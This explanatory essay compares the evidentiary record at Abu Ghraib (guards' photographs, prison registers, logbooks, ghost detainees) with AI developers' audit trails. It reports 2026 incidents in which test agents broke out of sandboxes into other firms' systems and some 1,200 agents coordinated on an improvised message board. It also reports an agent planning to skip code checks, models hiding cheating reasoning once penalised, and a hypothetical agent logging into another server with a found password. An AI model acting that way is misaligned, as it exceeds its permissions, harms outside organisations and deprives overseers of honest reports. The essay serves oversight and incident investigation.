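# Abu Ghraib and AI audit trails: whether an institution's own records can reveal its failures

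## What counts as an institution's own record

Many institutions record much of what they do. A prison keeps a register of the people it holds, a hospital keeps charts, and a software company keeps logs of what its machines did and when. When something goes wrong, investigators usually ask for these records first, and often the institution under suspicion both made them and still has them. Whether such records can reveal the institution's own failures is an old problem in military and criminal justice. It now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI developers run systems that act on computers with little supervision, and the developers hold most of the evidence about what those systems do.

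Abu Ghraib was a prison 20 miles west of Baghdad where the US Army held captured Iraqis from 2003 to 2006. According to CNN's *Iraq Prison Abuse Scandal Fast Facts*, it held as many as 3,800 people at the height of the scandal, most of them in tents in the yards, while the abuse took place indoors in cell blocks 1A and 1B. In late 2003 the 800th Military Police Brigade supplied the guards, including the 372nd Military Police Company, and the 205th Military Intelligence Brigade ran the interrogations. From 19 November the intelligence brigade's commander was also in charge of the whole base. In January 2004 the army appointed Major General Antonio Taguba to investigate the police brigade. He found that between October and December 2003 guards had beaten detainees, kept them naked for days, forced them into sexual poses and photographed them. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *United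 States, The Taguba Report* abridges his findings. The public learned of the abuse on 28 April 2004, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes II* broadcast some of the guards' photographs, which another soldier had reported to his superiors in January. Two days later *The New Yorker* published Seymour Hersh's account of Taguba's report.

The AI cases date from July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, a little over a week apart, that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Guards at Abu Ghraib tortured people, which is far graver than anything in the AI cases. The comparison holds only for evidence: who made a record, who held it, who could change it, who read it and who heard about it.

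### What an AI developer records

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands and using tools over many steps. To find out why a program crashes, for example, an agent will open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again, perhaps hundreds of times. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents as systems that "accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world". The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called a harness or scaffold, turns some of that text into commands, runs them and feeds the results back to the model. Since the commands and their results pass through this software, it is a convenient place to record them.

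The saved record of one such run is a transcript, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, tool use, reasoning and intermediate results. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes testers generating thousands of transcripts, each equal to dozens of pages of text. Some agents' runs are far longer.

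A transcript usually includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. Commands show investigators what an agent did, and the chain of thought may also show what it was trying to do. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping the automatic checks on its code. They also cite a finding that when developers penalise a model in training for reasoning about cheating, the model can keep cheating but leave that reasoning out. How far a chain of thought should be trusted therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which outsiders rarely know in detail.

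Developers commonly test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to keep the agent apart from other systems. OpenAI describes its sandbox as separate from both the company's internal infrastructure and the public internet. Few sandboxes are completely sealed, though. An agent that writes software needs to install software, so OpenAI gave its agents tools such as a command line and a way to fetch packages (ready-made pieces of code) from an internal server, and it controlled the network connection separately. An agent could escape through any such opening, but a log kept there could also record the escape.

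An audit trail is the full set of logs an organisation keeps so that someone can later reconstruct and check what happened. It includes transcripts, network logs, security alerts and records of who started which test with what settings. Ezell and colleagues argue that anyone investigating an incident involving an AI agent needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public databases of AI incidents mostly lack this material because reporting is voluntary and the details can be sensitive.

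The developer normally makes these records, stores them and decides who sees them. There are exceptions. Anthropic relies on outside partners to create and help run some of its security tests, and a business that uses an agent in its own systems may have separate logs. But a member of the public, a regulator or a victim generally starts with only what the developer hands over.

### Official, private and outside records

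An official record is one that an institution makes as part of its duties. At Abu Ghraib, these records included the prisoner register and incident reports. At an AI company, the clearest example is the stored test run, which Fortune describes as a single session in which a model receives a task in a controlled environment while software logs its actions. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 stored runs for cases in which its model had reached the internet.

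A private record is one made by the people or systems that did the act, for their own purposes and outside official channels. The guards' photographs are the example from the prison. The closest AI counterpart is a message board that about 1,200 OpenAI agents improvised inside a package server in July 2026, when each should have been working in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. The board was private in the sense that its messages served the agents' tasks and were not part of the company's record-keeping; the word implies nothing about whether an agent has an inner life.

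An outside record is one made or held by someone the institution does not control, such as a victim's account, an inspector's notes or another company's logs. Several Abu Ghraib detainees described abuse, and Taguba judged their accounts credible because their statements were clear and other witnesses supported them. In the AI case, the outside record came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had been in its systems, but it did not know who. OpenAI confirmed its models' role five days later.

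Outside records are valuable because the institution cannot quietly edit them, but it may still control what the outsider sees. Taguba found that, on at least one occasion, a military police battalion at Abu Ghraib moved six to eight unregistered detainees around the prison to hide them from a visiting Red Cross team. An inspector could have honestly recorded everything she saw that day and still have missed them.

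Some records are hard to place in these categories. The kind of record depends on who made it and why, not on who holds it. A chain of thought resembles a private notebook because it comes from the agent whose conduct is in question, but it counts here as part of the official record because the developer's software routinely saves it. The message board was a private record, even though it was on OpenAI's own server from the first message.

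### Custody

Custody is possession of a record together with the power to keep, copy, alter, withhold or destroy it. Custody can change while the record stays the same. The guards first had custody of their photographs, and later the army's criminal investigators did. Taguba left the photographs out of the body of his report because they were very sensitive and prosecutions might follow, and he noted that the investigators and the prosecution team had them, as the ICRC text shows. Anyone reading only the report had to rely on his description. METR's investigators were in a comparable position in August 2026. They could ask OpenAI for data, and OpenAI supplied a great deal, but they could not take it from the company's systems themselves.

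A chain of custody is the documented history of who has held a piece of evidence, kept to show that nobody changed the evidence along the way. The familiar form is a label on a sealed bag, which each officer signs. According to the *Chain of Custody* entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the document records each person who handled the item, the date and time it was collected or transferred, and the reason for the transfer.

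NIST's *Chain Of Custody*, an entry in the forensic lexicon that NIST hosts, starts an item's history at its "point of collection", which leaves out what happened to a self-kept record before then. The gap for a photograph on a guard's disc runs from the camera to the investigator's desk, and for a computer log it runs from when the software wrote a line to when somebody collected a copy as evidence. If a company holds its own logs for six weeks before an investigator asks for them, even a perfect chain of custody from that day on cannot show what happened to them during those six weeks.

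A record is complete if it contains everything relevant, and it has integrity if its contents haven't changed since a person or program wrote them. A record can have either property without the other. Taguba found that the brigade's prisons routinely held people brought in by other government agencies without accounting for them or even knowing who they were. The interrogation centre at Abu Ghraib called them "ghost detainees". A register might omit such people even if nobody had altered a line of it. A log might include every command an agent ran, but with one entry that an engineer later rewrote. METR's investigation checked the two properties separately. It first estimated how much of the agents' activity its data captured, then looked for signs that agents had edited or deleted any of that data.

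Completeness is usually harder to establish than integrity. An investigator can test integrity by comparing the record with an earlier copy, and engineers can build tamper-evident logs, in which later changes leave a detectable trace. An entry that was never made leaves no such trace. To find the gap, the investigator has to compare the record with another source, such as a head count of the cells or the logs of the company at the other end of the connection. This is much of the reason outside records matter so much.

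Neither property guarantees that a record is true. Anthropic's guide to agent tests gives the example of an agent whose transcript ends with a message that it has booked a flight. The message is true only if the airline's database contains the reservation. The transcript could be whole and untouched, and its last line could still be false. An incident report that described a beating as a fall would also be false, however carefully a clerk preserved it.

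### Five questions to ask of any record

These distinctions reduce to five questions, which apply equally to a prison register, a photograph and a transcript:

1. Did anyone, or any system, record the event?
2. Did the holder keep the record?
3. Is the record unaltered?
4. Did anyone read it?
5. Did it reach someone able to act?

The first covers false entries as well as missing ones, because a report that describes a beating as a fall does not record the beating. It also covers things that people only say aloud. A sergeant told Taguba's inquiry that he had never seen written rules for wing 1A and knew of them by word of mouth. Investigators can learn of such instructions only from the memories of those who heard them.

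Failures on the second question can happen without bad intent. A company may delete old logs on a schedule to save storage, and an investigator who arrives a month late is no better off than if someone had destroyed them on purpose. The third question is about integrity, and it does not strictly follow the others in order, because people can read an altered record and act on it, which may do more damage than having no record.

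Reading records used to be the easy part, but it is a serious obstacle when there are thousands of transcripts, and developers increasingly give the job to machines. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. A machine's review can count as an answer to the fourth question, provided the machine produces a warning and sends it somewhere.

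Being "able to act" requires authority and some understanding of what the record means. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring can trigger automated safeguards as well as human review, so a program that halts a run may sometimes be enough. Other cases require someone senior who understands the problem. OpenAI's staff had already linked an alert in June 2026 to agents using the package server as a message board, but by OpenAI's account, the significance of this was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response.

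The five questions apply to each record separately, so a single event can have an official record that fails the first question and a private record that passes all five.

An invented case shows how a record can pass four of them and fail the last. Suppose a developer tests an agent over a weekend. The agent's task is to repair a program inside a sandbox, but it finds a working password in an old file and uses it to log in to another firm's server. The transcript contains the command and the server's reply. The system saves the transcript to storage that no one can overwrite, and a later check confirms that it is unchanged. On Monday it is read by a reviewer whose job is to weed out invalid test results. She marks the run "unexpected network access" and enters it in a spreadsheet of faulty tests, and the team that maintains the test drops the run from the average score. The security team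 could have closed the connection and called the other firm, but it does not receive the spreadsheet and learns of the login six weeks later, when the other firm calls.

Better logging would not have changed that outcome. The developer had everything it needed by Monday afternoon except a rule about whom the reviewer had to tell.

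## The photographs the guards took

In the autumn of 2003, the guards in cell block 1A used their own digital cameras to photograph scenery and each other, as soldiers abroad usually do. They also photographed prisoners they had stripped, hooded or piled on top of one another. The pictures stayed on the guards' own computers and discs until January 2004, when another soldier gave some to army investigators.

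### How the guards made and shared the pictures

*The Abu Ghraib files*, an annotated archive that the online magazine Salon published in 2006, contains 279 photographs of abuse. Of these, 173 came from a Sony camera owned by Corporal Charles Graner. Other guards took the rest, for various reasons.

Specialist Sabrina Harman hoped to become a forensic photographer after the army. Philip Gourevitch, a *New Yorker* writer who worked on a book about the photographs with the filmmaker Errol Morris, describes her early pictures in the WNYC Studios radio interview *Standard Bearers*. The pictures show naked prisoners chained to the bars of their cells or tied in painful positions, and no Americans are visible. Harman said she wanted to record "what was allowed", and she wrote home about her misgivings. Gourevitch says the guards took one set of pictures to show to medics and military lawyers and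 ask whether the treatment was acceptable.

On the night of 7 November, the guards received seven prisoners whom the army suspected of starting a riot, stripped them and forced them into a human pyramid. According to a passage that Möller quotes in an essay on the photographs, the guards did almost everything to the naked prisoners that night for the cameras, whereas on earlier nights they had photographed abuse that was already going on. Major General George Fay, who led one of the army's later inquiries, told CBS News' *Exposing The Truth Of Abu Ghraib* (2006) that Graner's group took the vast majority of the Abu Ghraib pictures for their own sadistic amusement, although in a few cases military intelligence officers had asked them to "soften up" a prisoner.

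The guards' motives matter to an investigator because they determined what the guards photographed. A guard who wanted a souvenir put friends in the picture, which later made them easy to identify. Harman's early pictures showed conditions on the wing but not the people who had created those conditions.

### Darby's disc

Specialist Joseph Darby belonged to the same company but worked in an office, away from the cells. He wanted some scenic pictures to send home, so he asked Graner, the unit's keen photographer, who gave him two CDs. Darby copied them and returned the originals. Looking through the files later, he saw views of Iraq and then the pyramid, which he first took for American soldiers fooling about. The next picture showed Graner and another soldier, Lynndie England, standing behind it. Darby told New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) that only one of the CDs held the abuse pictures,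 which probably explains why Fox News' *Whistleblower in Abu Ghraib Case Feared Revenge* mentions a single disc. In the Fox article, Darby said he was still not sure why Graner had given it to him. Graner may have forgotten what was on it, or assumed that Darby wouldn't care.

Darby made another disc, put it in an envelope with an anonymous letter and took it to the Criminal Investigation Command (CID), the army's detective service, at the prison. He said someone had left it in his office. Within 45 minutes an investigator came to find him, promised to keep his name secret and learned the true story. The US Army (2007) case file records the report at 22:15 on 13 January 2004.

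At that moment the CID had a copy of a copy, with no documented history before Darby's envelope. It needed the guards' own computers and discs, and the guards had time to tamper with them. Darby told CBS that the suspects kept their weapons and moved freely around the prison for almost a month. According to the army's file, one soldier gave others a "computer cleaning disk" after the inquiry began, and they used it to remove pictures from their machines. Nobody can now establish whether any of those pictures were the only copies. Many photographs survived because the guards had already passed copies around, whereas a single official log on one computer would have been easier to destroy.

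The same file shows that Darby was not the first to report the abuse. A soldier who was present on 7 November took no part in it and "immediately reported the incident to his chain of command". The CID opened this case more than two months later, after Darby's visit. The photographs may not fully explain why Darby's report led to a case, because the two reports also went to different people. The soldier told his superiors, who had reason to keep the matter quiet. Darby told detectives, whose job was to open a case, and his disc made the matter very hard to dismiss as a rumour.

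### How the pictures reached the press

Darby says he never wanted the press to have the pictures. Someone else gave them to reporters. TIME reports that CBS and Seymour Hersh of *The New Yorker* both received photographs, but names no source for either.

More is publicly known about how CBS learned of the story. According to Dan Rather Journalist's *Court Martial In Iraq (Abu Ghraib)*, a page in an online archive about the CBS anchor, it began when the producer Dana Roberson and a military contact discussed the abuse and the existence of photographs by telephone. Roberson and a fellow producer, Mary Mapes, travelled to Kuwait, spoke to about a dozen sources and checked that the pictures were genuine.

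*60 Minutes II* was preparing to broadcast in mid-April when the Pentagon asked it to wait. Nieman Reports' *CBS Lets the Pentagon Taint Its News Process* describes two postponements. The first lasted a week, during which the producers hoped to get an interview with a general, which Roberson thought would carry more weight than one with the lieutenant colonel available to them. The day before the new date, General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, asked Rather to hold off again. Associated Press' *CBS delayed airing of abuse* dates a call from Myers to eight days before the broadcast. Both descriptions fit 20 April, since the programme aired on Wednesdays and finally ran on the 28th. Myers cited the fighting around Fallujah and the danger to American hostages, and he later confirmed making the call, as Younge reported in *CBS delayed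 report on Iraqi prison abuse after military chief's plea*.

Rather told viewers about the delay at the end of the programme. In his statement, which ColdType reprints, he said that CBS was now going ahead because the photographs were beginning to circulate elsewhere and other journalists were about to publish. The executive producer, Jeff Fager, defended the wait. He said that it had given CBS time to learn more about the military's investigations, and that he had dreaded refusing Myers and then hearing of a dead American soldier with one of the photographs hung around his neck. Nieman Reports accused him of giving in to government pressure. Rather sued CBS in 2007. In the complaint, which emptywheel's *CBS Collaborates in Torture* (2007) quotes, he alleged that management had tried to bury the story to please the Bush administration. Whether or not that is true, both sides agree that CBS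 held the story at the Pentagon's request. The army was able to influence when the public saw copies it did not hold, but only until a competitor had copies too.

### What happened to Darby

Hersh's article in *The New Yorker* revealed Darby's role, although few people in Iraq seem to have noticed. Then, in May, Darby was watching Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld testify to Congress on television over lunch in a mess hall when Rumsfeld thanked him by name. Darby told CBS that everyone in the unit knew within four hours.

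Darby's fellow soldiers reacted better than he had feared, but in his home town of Cumberland, Maryland, neighbours called him a traitor and his wife heard people say that he was a dead man. The army flew him home early and advised him never to go back to Cumberland, after a security assessment warned that someone could shoot into his house from the road. He and his wife lived on a military base with bodyguards for almost six months, then moved to a place they have not disclosed. Six of the seven guards in the case went to prison, and Darby testified against Graner.

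Darby has said that he would do it again. But getting the guards' private photographs to investigators depended on one man's willingness to take this risk, and the promise of secrecy that helped persuade him to talk lasted about four months. He suspects that if Graner had given the CDs to somebody else, they might have gone unreported.

### From loose files to a timeline

Photographs are weak evidence until someone establishes when, where and with which camera each was taken, and who is in it. The CID assigned much of this work to Special Agent Brent Pack.

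Investigators first had to gather the material and record who held it. They seized a laptop and CDs, and the army's file lists eighteen custody documents. They also recorded separately whose camera had taken each picture and whose disc it was found on. The file describes photographs of one October incident as taken with a named person's camera and found on a named person's compact disc (the army has blacked out the names). The distinction matters because guards swapped files, so the owner of a disc had not necessarily taken the pictures on it.

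Morris told Meyer (2008), in *Errol Morris on Abu Ghraib*, that Pack then put all the photographs in chronological order and worked out which camera had taken each. Pack relied on data that a digital camera writes into the image file, including the date and time. Copying a file may change the date shown in a computer's folder listing, but the data inside the file normally stays the same.

These times are only as accurate as the camera's clock. An owner may never have set it, or may have left it on American time. A clock that is wrong by a fixed amount still puts one camera's pictures in the right order, so the error matters mainly when an investigator tries to combine pictures from several cameras.

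An investigator can align the pictures from two cameras by finding a moment that both captured. Suppose camera A stamps its picture of a prisoner in a doorway at 21:10, and camera B stamps the same moment at 17:40. B's clock is three and a half hours behind A's, so the investigator adds three and a half hours to every picture from B and merges the two sets into one sequence. Camera A's clock may also be wrong. An investigator who has the camera can compare its clock with a reliable one. Otherwise, the investigator can use a photographed event with a known time, such as a prisoner's arrival recorded in the guards' logbook. This method assumes that nobody reset either clock between pictures, which shared moments on other nights can test.

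The result is harder to fake than any single file. Anyone with the right software can change the date inside one picture, but a forger inventing a whole evening would have to alter the files from several cameras consistently and show the same people in the same places from different angles.

A timeline also gives detectives something specific to ask about. On 14 November somebody took nine photographs showing a prisoner with a cut chin, the blood on the wall and the stages of his treatment. None of them proves how he got the cut, but when the CID asked, a witness named the person who had pushed him into the wall, and that person admitted it. Another prisoner described being forced to stand in a barrel of cold water. Photographs showed him in it, interrogation reports identified his interrogator, and guards told the CID that they had abused him on instructions. In both cases the photographs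 confirmed that something had happened, and investigators learned the cause from other evidence.

According to Design Observer (2008), the time data provided the evidence needed to convict the photographers. The data is less useful against anyone who gave instructions outside the frame or didn't own a camera.

The CID, which held the photographs and decided what they meant, had some of its own conduct to explain. The most famous photograph shows a hooded man standing on a box with wires attached to his hands. Salon found that the CID had been interrogating him over the kidnapping and murder of two American soldiers. A CID spokesman confirmed that the agency had suspended one of its agents in 2004 and later found him "derelict in his duties" for his part in prisoner abuse.

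### Two counts that do not match

Nobody has publicly explained how many photographs of abuse the army had. Salon obtained two forensic reports. An examiner in Tikrit completed the first on 6 June 2004. It covered a laptop and eight CDs and listed 1,325 images and 93 videos of "suspected detainee abuse". The second came from Fort Belvoir in Virginia a month later. It covered twelve CDs and listed about 280 photographs and 19 videos of "possible detainee abuse". The set Salon published, with 279 photographs and 19 videos, matches the second report.

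The two examiners looked at different material, since only the first had the laptop. Copying may explain much of the rest of the difference. If six guards had kept the same picture, a count of files would include it six times and a count of distinct pictures once. No published army document confirms this guess. Mother Jones' *The Missing Abu Ghraib Photos* speculates that a closer look may also have ruled out pictures that only seemed to show abuse, such as those of a prisoner with an old injury. A Pentagon spokesman told the magazine that the department knew of no abuse images from Abu Ghraib that were not already public.

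Comparing the two sets file by file would settle the question. The army's final report attaches a copy of a 6 June 2004 analysis of computers and discs, apparently the Tikrit one, and lists the original's whereabouts as "unknown". The army had clearly not lost everything, but outsiders have had to take its word that there was a good reason the count fell by more than a thousand images.

The custody problems continued. In December 2005, almost two years after Darby's report, an army reserve command in Pennsylvania found computers and ledger books with Abu Ghraib material in an office safe. The CID obtained search authority, examined them and found nothing of evidential value. That was lucky, because most of the trials were already over.

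### What the cameras missed

Even a complete set would have left out much of the abuse. Salon notes that the abuse in the pictures did not take place during interrogation sessions. An independent panel under the former defense secretary James Schlesinger concluded in 2004 that some of the worst abuses happened during interrogations and that nobody photographed them. The cameras belonged mainly to guards on the night shift, so the collection shows more of what they did in the corridor than of what interrogators did behind closed doors.

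Somebody also seems to have tried to hide the corridor. A witness told the CID that after informing a superior about the abuse of 7 November, he helped find a wooden wall, which went up where it would block the view into the wing.

The lack of a photograph is weak evidence that nothing happened. In March 2006 *The New York Times* wrongly identified the hooded man on the box as Ali Shalal Qaissi. Salon's copy of the CID archive showed that all five pictures of the scene were of another prisoner. The guards had photographed a man matching Qaissi's description on the same night, but not on the box. Salon added that he might have suffered similar treatment without any record of it.

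The death of Manadel al-Jamadi shows most clearly how much a picture can leave out. Al-Jamadi, one of the CIA's unregistered prisoners, died at Abu Ghraib in November 2003 while a CIA officer was interrogating him. About 16 hours later, his body was in a shower room, in a bag packed with ice, while officials worked out how to remove it. Harman and Graner went in with a camera. In the picture that became notorious, Harman leans over the corpse, smiling and giving a thumbs-up.

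She had no part in killing him, though many viewers assumed she had. Gourevitch says she struck the same pose in every photograph of her in Iraq. Her other pictures from that room matter far more as evidence. She opened the bag, moved the ice, noticed that someone had dressed his wounds after death, and photographed them one by one in increasing detail. Gourevitch calls these pictures the only visual evidence of a murder that the army systematically covered up.

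The army's file makes the visit to the shower room look worse, because it records that one of the soldiers removed a piece of gauze from the dead man's right eye, "possibly altering potential evidence". Removing the gauze made an injury visible to the camera, but it also disturbed the body before any later examination. The file also cites a separate CID case on the death with a 2003 case number, so detectives had a file on it before they received Darby's disc. The army therefore already knew about the death, but the photographs gave people outside the army a reason to doubt whatever account it gave.

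The pictures establish that a man was dead, that he had particular injuries and that someone had bandaged him. They show Harman but not the interrogator or the interrogation, so investigators needed testimony and CIA records to find out who was in the room, what those people did to him and who decided to put the body on ice. The army ruled the death a homicide, but nobody at the CIA had been prosecuted for it when Salon published its archive in 2006.

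### Did the pictures expose a policy or protect it?

This contrast is central to a long argument about the photographs. Morris, whose documentary *Standard Operating Procedure* came out in 2008, told Meyer that they "served as a cover-up as well as an exposé". He thinks the pictures lead viewers to believe they have seen everything worth seeing, so nobody looks further. Gourevitch describes how this worked politically. People around the world first saw the pictures as proof of American policy, and *The Economist* put the hooded man on its cover with a call for Rumsfeld to resign. Then the administration turned attention to the individuals in the pictures, which became a way to contain the problem.

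Pack, one of the investigators, divided the pictures into those that showed crimes and those that showed standard operating procedure, which gave Morris's film its title. He put the picture of the hooded man in the second group. Morris told Eye For Film's *Ghraib injustice* that this may have been the most surprising moment of the film. If the army had approved a practice, a photograph of it was not evidence of an offence, however cruel it looked. Most of Harman's early pictures were also in the second group. The sorting was not entirely consistent, though, because the CID's final report includes the hood, the wires and the threat of electrocution in its account of the abuse.

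Danner's *Abu Ghraib* (2004) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same collection. He argues that the pictures undermined the "few bad apples" story from the start, since some of them showed military intelligence soldiers helping with abuse that they supposedly knew nothing about. He thinks the photographs contained enough evidence to widen the inquiry, and he blames the officials who declined to pursue it. This seems right as far as the CID is concerned. In its final report, the CID listed 31 suspects, including officers, interrogators and civilian contractors, and found probable cause against all but two. Several of those cases rest on interviews rather than photographs. Yet by March 2006 the army had prosecuted only nine enlisted soldiers, and many of the others received reprimands.

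Gourevitch overstates his case when he says that nobody who was missing from the photographs or ranked above staff sergeant was prosecuted. The army court-martialled a lieutenant colonel who had helped run the interrogation centre, though in 2007 the court acquitted him of the charges about the treatment of detainees. Still, the general pattern supports Gourevitch. It was easier to convict a soldier photographed smiling beside a prisoner than an officer who had given a spoken order.

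The guards' side of the story also calls for caution, because Morris and Gourevitch relied heavily on interviews with soldiers who had good reason to say they were following orders. When the radio interviewer Bob Garfield asked whether the perpetrators had persuaded him that they weren't guilty, Gourevitch replied that explaining what they did is different from excusing it, and that the same people could be disturbed by the abuse and still fool around with it. Other evidence supports part of the guards' account. Darby, who had no need to protect them, also said that prisoner abuse began before his unit arrived, and Salon matched some of the treatment in the pictures, including forced nudity and stress positions, to techniques that Rumsfeld had approved for other prisoners.

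That support does not extend to every picture. No known policy called for a human pyramid, and the guards seem to have posed it mainly for the photograph. The early pictures of men chained to their cells are better evidence of what the institution permitted, and they led to no prosecutions.

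## The prison's official records

The soldiers who ran Abu Ghraib also kept daily records. They registered and counted prisoners, kept a logbook of each shift, and filed a report when someone escaped or a guard opened fire. Taguba had orders to investigate escapes and miscounts as well as abuse, so he examined these records in February 2004. He reported the results in Part Two of the *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade* (2004).

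### Counts and registers

Each prisoner had a serial number on an identity band, and clerks entered arrivals and releases in two army databases. A manifest listed who was in each compound. When guards moved a prisoner, they filled in a "change sheet", which a clerk used to update the manifest. The 320th Military Police Battalion had created this form itself.

Taguba thought it essential to make these corrections within 24 hours. At Abu Ghraib they often took as long as four days, which the battalion's officers blamed on a shortage of staff. They had a point. By Taguba's figures, one battalion was guarding 6,000 to 7,000 people there, and army doctrine allowed for about 4,000. (CNN's peak figure of 3,800 is much lower, so even the size of the prison's population depends on the source.)

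Guards could check the manifest by headcount or by roll call. A headcount gave only a number, while a roll call showed who was missing because guards compared each prisoner's band with the list. The battalion's own rules required it to account for prisoners at least four times a day, but its journals showed that guards often hadn't done so, or hadn't written it down. An army manual called for two full roll calls a day, but the battalion held two a week. Headcount methods also varied between compounds. In some, the prisoners lined up in tens or sat in rows, and in others the guards herded everyone to one end and counted them as they walked back.

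Late corrections make escapes hard to notice. Suppose a manifest lists 500 men. On Monday the guards move three of them to another compound, but the clerk doesn't process the change sheets right away. On Tuesday night a fourth man escapes. Wednesday's headcount is 496, but the guard is used to being a few short and assumes the paperwork will explain it. When the clerk catches up on Friday, the staff find that one man is missing, but nobody is sure when he left. Taguba found no indication that the battalion's operations centre acted at once when a count was wrong or a prisoner was lost.

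The army later fixed some of these problems. *Taguba Report 35 Findings* (2005), a set of slides from the military's Joint Staff, describes twice-daily counts by serial number, with all prisoner movement stopped for at least an hour before each, and a new tracking system at Abu Ghraib that could update the manifest immediately.

### Escapes and incident reports

Nobody knew how many prisoners had escaped. The documents that Taguba received showed 27 escapes or attempts across the brigade's prisons. Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, who commanded the brigade, told him there had been more than 32, and another passage of Taguba's report puts the number above 35. A platoon leader at Abu Ghraib knew of at least two undocumented escapes, one from a work party and one through a window. Taguba thought it highly likely that soldiers had written off several others as administrative errors.

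The reports that did exist gave little detail. On 7 November 2003 guards handing out the noon meal noticed a man was missing, but the incident report does not explain how he got out. The next day's report gives the number of escapees as "5-6". Taguba lists ten riots, escapes and shootings at Abu Ghraib from November to mid-January, and he received no findings, causes or corrective action for eight of them. He also asked for the reviews that units are supposed to hold after serious incidents, but received none.

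On 14 January 2004, the day after Darby went to the detectives, a prisoner escaped because an Iraqi guard signed him out for a work party and disappeared with him. The entry was presumably in order, so anyone who checked only that each absent prisoner had a signature would have found nothing wrong.

The incident reports on Taguba's list deal with threats to the prison's security, such as escapes, fights and attacks on guards. The list includes the missing man of 7 November but not the human pyramid that guards built in cell block 1A that same night, since it wasn't a riot, an escape or a shooting. A unit could have filed every report on time without recording any abuse.

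An investigation into a shooting identified a large part of the problem in 1A. On 24 November a prisoner there got hold of a pistol, and he and a military policeman were shot when soldiers searched his cell. Colonel Bruce Falcone, who investigated, found that the relationship between the guards and military intelligence was ambiguous. *Records related to the Taguba Report*, the American Civil Liberties Union's index of the report's annexes, quotes the inquiry as finding it "difficult to understand whom the Military Police work for", particularly in the area for intelligence prisoners.

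### What the logbooks contained

The logbooks were more revealing than the formal reports. The ACLU's index quotes several entries from the 320th Battalion's logbooks. On 16 September 2003, at 10:45, a soldier wrote that work had continued on "jail beautification for VIP's". An entry from four hours later records that a detainee "was stripped down per M/I" (military intelligence) and was standing naked in his cell.

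That entry is an official record, made at the time, of a prisoner's forced nudity and of who had asked for it. It predates the abuse in Taguba's main findings, which ran from October to December. It supports some guards' later statements to detectives that intelligence staff wanted prisoners stripped, although it doesn't name who gave the instruction. At the end of November it was still unsettled who decided whether prisoners got clothes. A soldier wrote then that Lieutenant Colonel Steven Jordan, the director of the interrogation centre, had told him he would arrange for the military police to decide what prisoners in 1A and 1B received, including clothes.

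The logbooks do better than one might expect on the first of the five questions, whether anyone recorded the event, but they fail on the fourth. Taguba found many flippant and unprofessional comments in the journals and no indication that anyone in the chain of command had ever reviewed them. The soldiers who wrote about stripping a prisoner don't seem to have expected trouble for it, either because they thought it was permitted or because they knew nobody would look.

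### Ghost detainees

"Other government agencies" (OGA), a phrase soldiers commonly used for the CIA, brought unregistered prisoners to the brigade's prisons. These "ghost detainees" had no serial numbers, so they were not listed on any manifest and guards could not discover at roll call that one was missing.

An auditor normally checks a register by picking a name from it, going to the cell and confirming that the person is there. This catches escapes and clerical mistakes, but it cannot catch ghost detainees, whom the army hid by leaving them off the register. Even if the army had corrected every change sheet within the hour, those detainees would still have been missing from the list.

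To find detainees missing from the records, an auditor has to start with the cells and look up each person there. The auditor needs access to every cell, and nobody can move between cells during the check. The 320th Battalion defeated this kind of check by moving ghost detainees around to hide them from the Red Cross. Taguba called the manoeuvre deceptive and a violation of international law. Halting all movements for an hour, as the army later did, makes this harder, but only if someone other than the guards enforces the halt.

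Taguba cites a single annex for this finding, which the ACLU index identifies as Jordan's testimony. He learned of the ghost detainees from a witness who knew about them.

The logbooks did contain some hints of unregistered prisoners. Shortly after midnight on 22 September a soldier recorded moving "one OGA inmate" to a cell in 1A, and a week later somebody moved "2 OGA prisoners" for interrogation. Neither entry, as the index quotes it, gives a serial number, although an entry made later on the day of the second move, about a prisoner whom military intelligence wanted in isolation, does. This does not prove that the three OGA prisoners were unregistered, but an auditor who compared the logbooks with the register would have had good reason to ask who they were.

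### Two warnings in the autumn of 2003

The Red Cross visits prisoners in wartime and normally reports its findings only to the authority that holds them, since governments might otherwise refuse to let it in. Its delegates visited Abu Ghraib in October 2003. According to its report of February 2004, which leaked to the press that May, they found guards in 1A keeping prisoners naked in dark, empty cells. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation. The intelligence officer in charge of interrogation told them it was "part of the process".

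The delegates gave their findings to the coalition's military command in early November. General Fay, in his later inquiry, criticised the command's reply, dated 24 December and signed by Karpinski, for glossing over the abuse almost to the point of denial. People with the authority to act had therefore received the warning more than two months before the army opened its criminal investigation. Because the warning was confidential, nobody outside could ask what they had done about it. Many of the worst abuses happened while the command was preparing its reply.

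The army had also sent its own inspectors. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, the commander in Iraq, had asked for a review of the whole detention system, including prisoner databases and records. Major General Donald Ryder, the army's chief military policeman, led the review from 13 October to 6 November with a team that included legal, medical and computing experts. According to Taguba's summary, the team found flawed or vague procedures at several sites but "no military police units purposely applying inappropriate confinement practices".

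Taguba noted that many of the abuses took place during or near the time of the visit by Ryder's team. An annex to his report dates one incident to 28 and 29 October, and the pyramid incident came a day after the team finished. He still called Ryder's findings "thorough and precise" and wanted the army to carry out the recommendations immediately. These included clearly separating guards' work from that of intelligence staff, so Ryder had recognized the danger of mixing the two, even if he had not seen the abuse.

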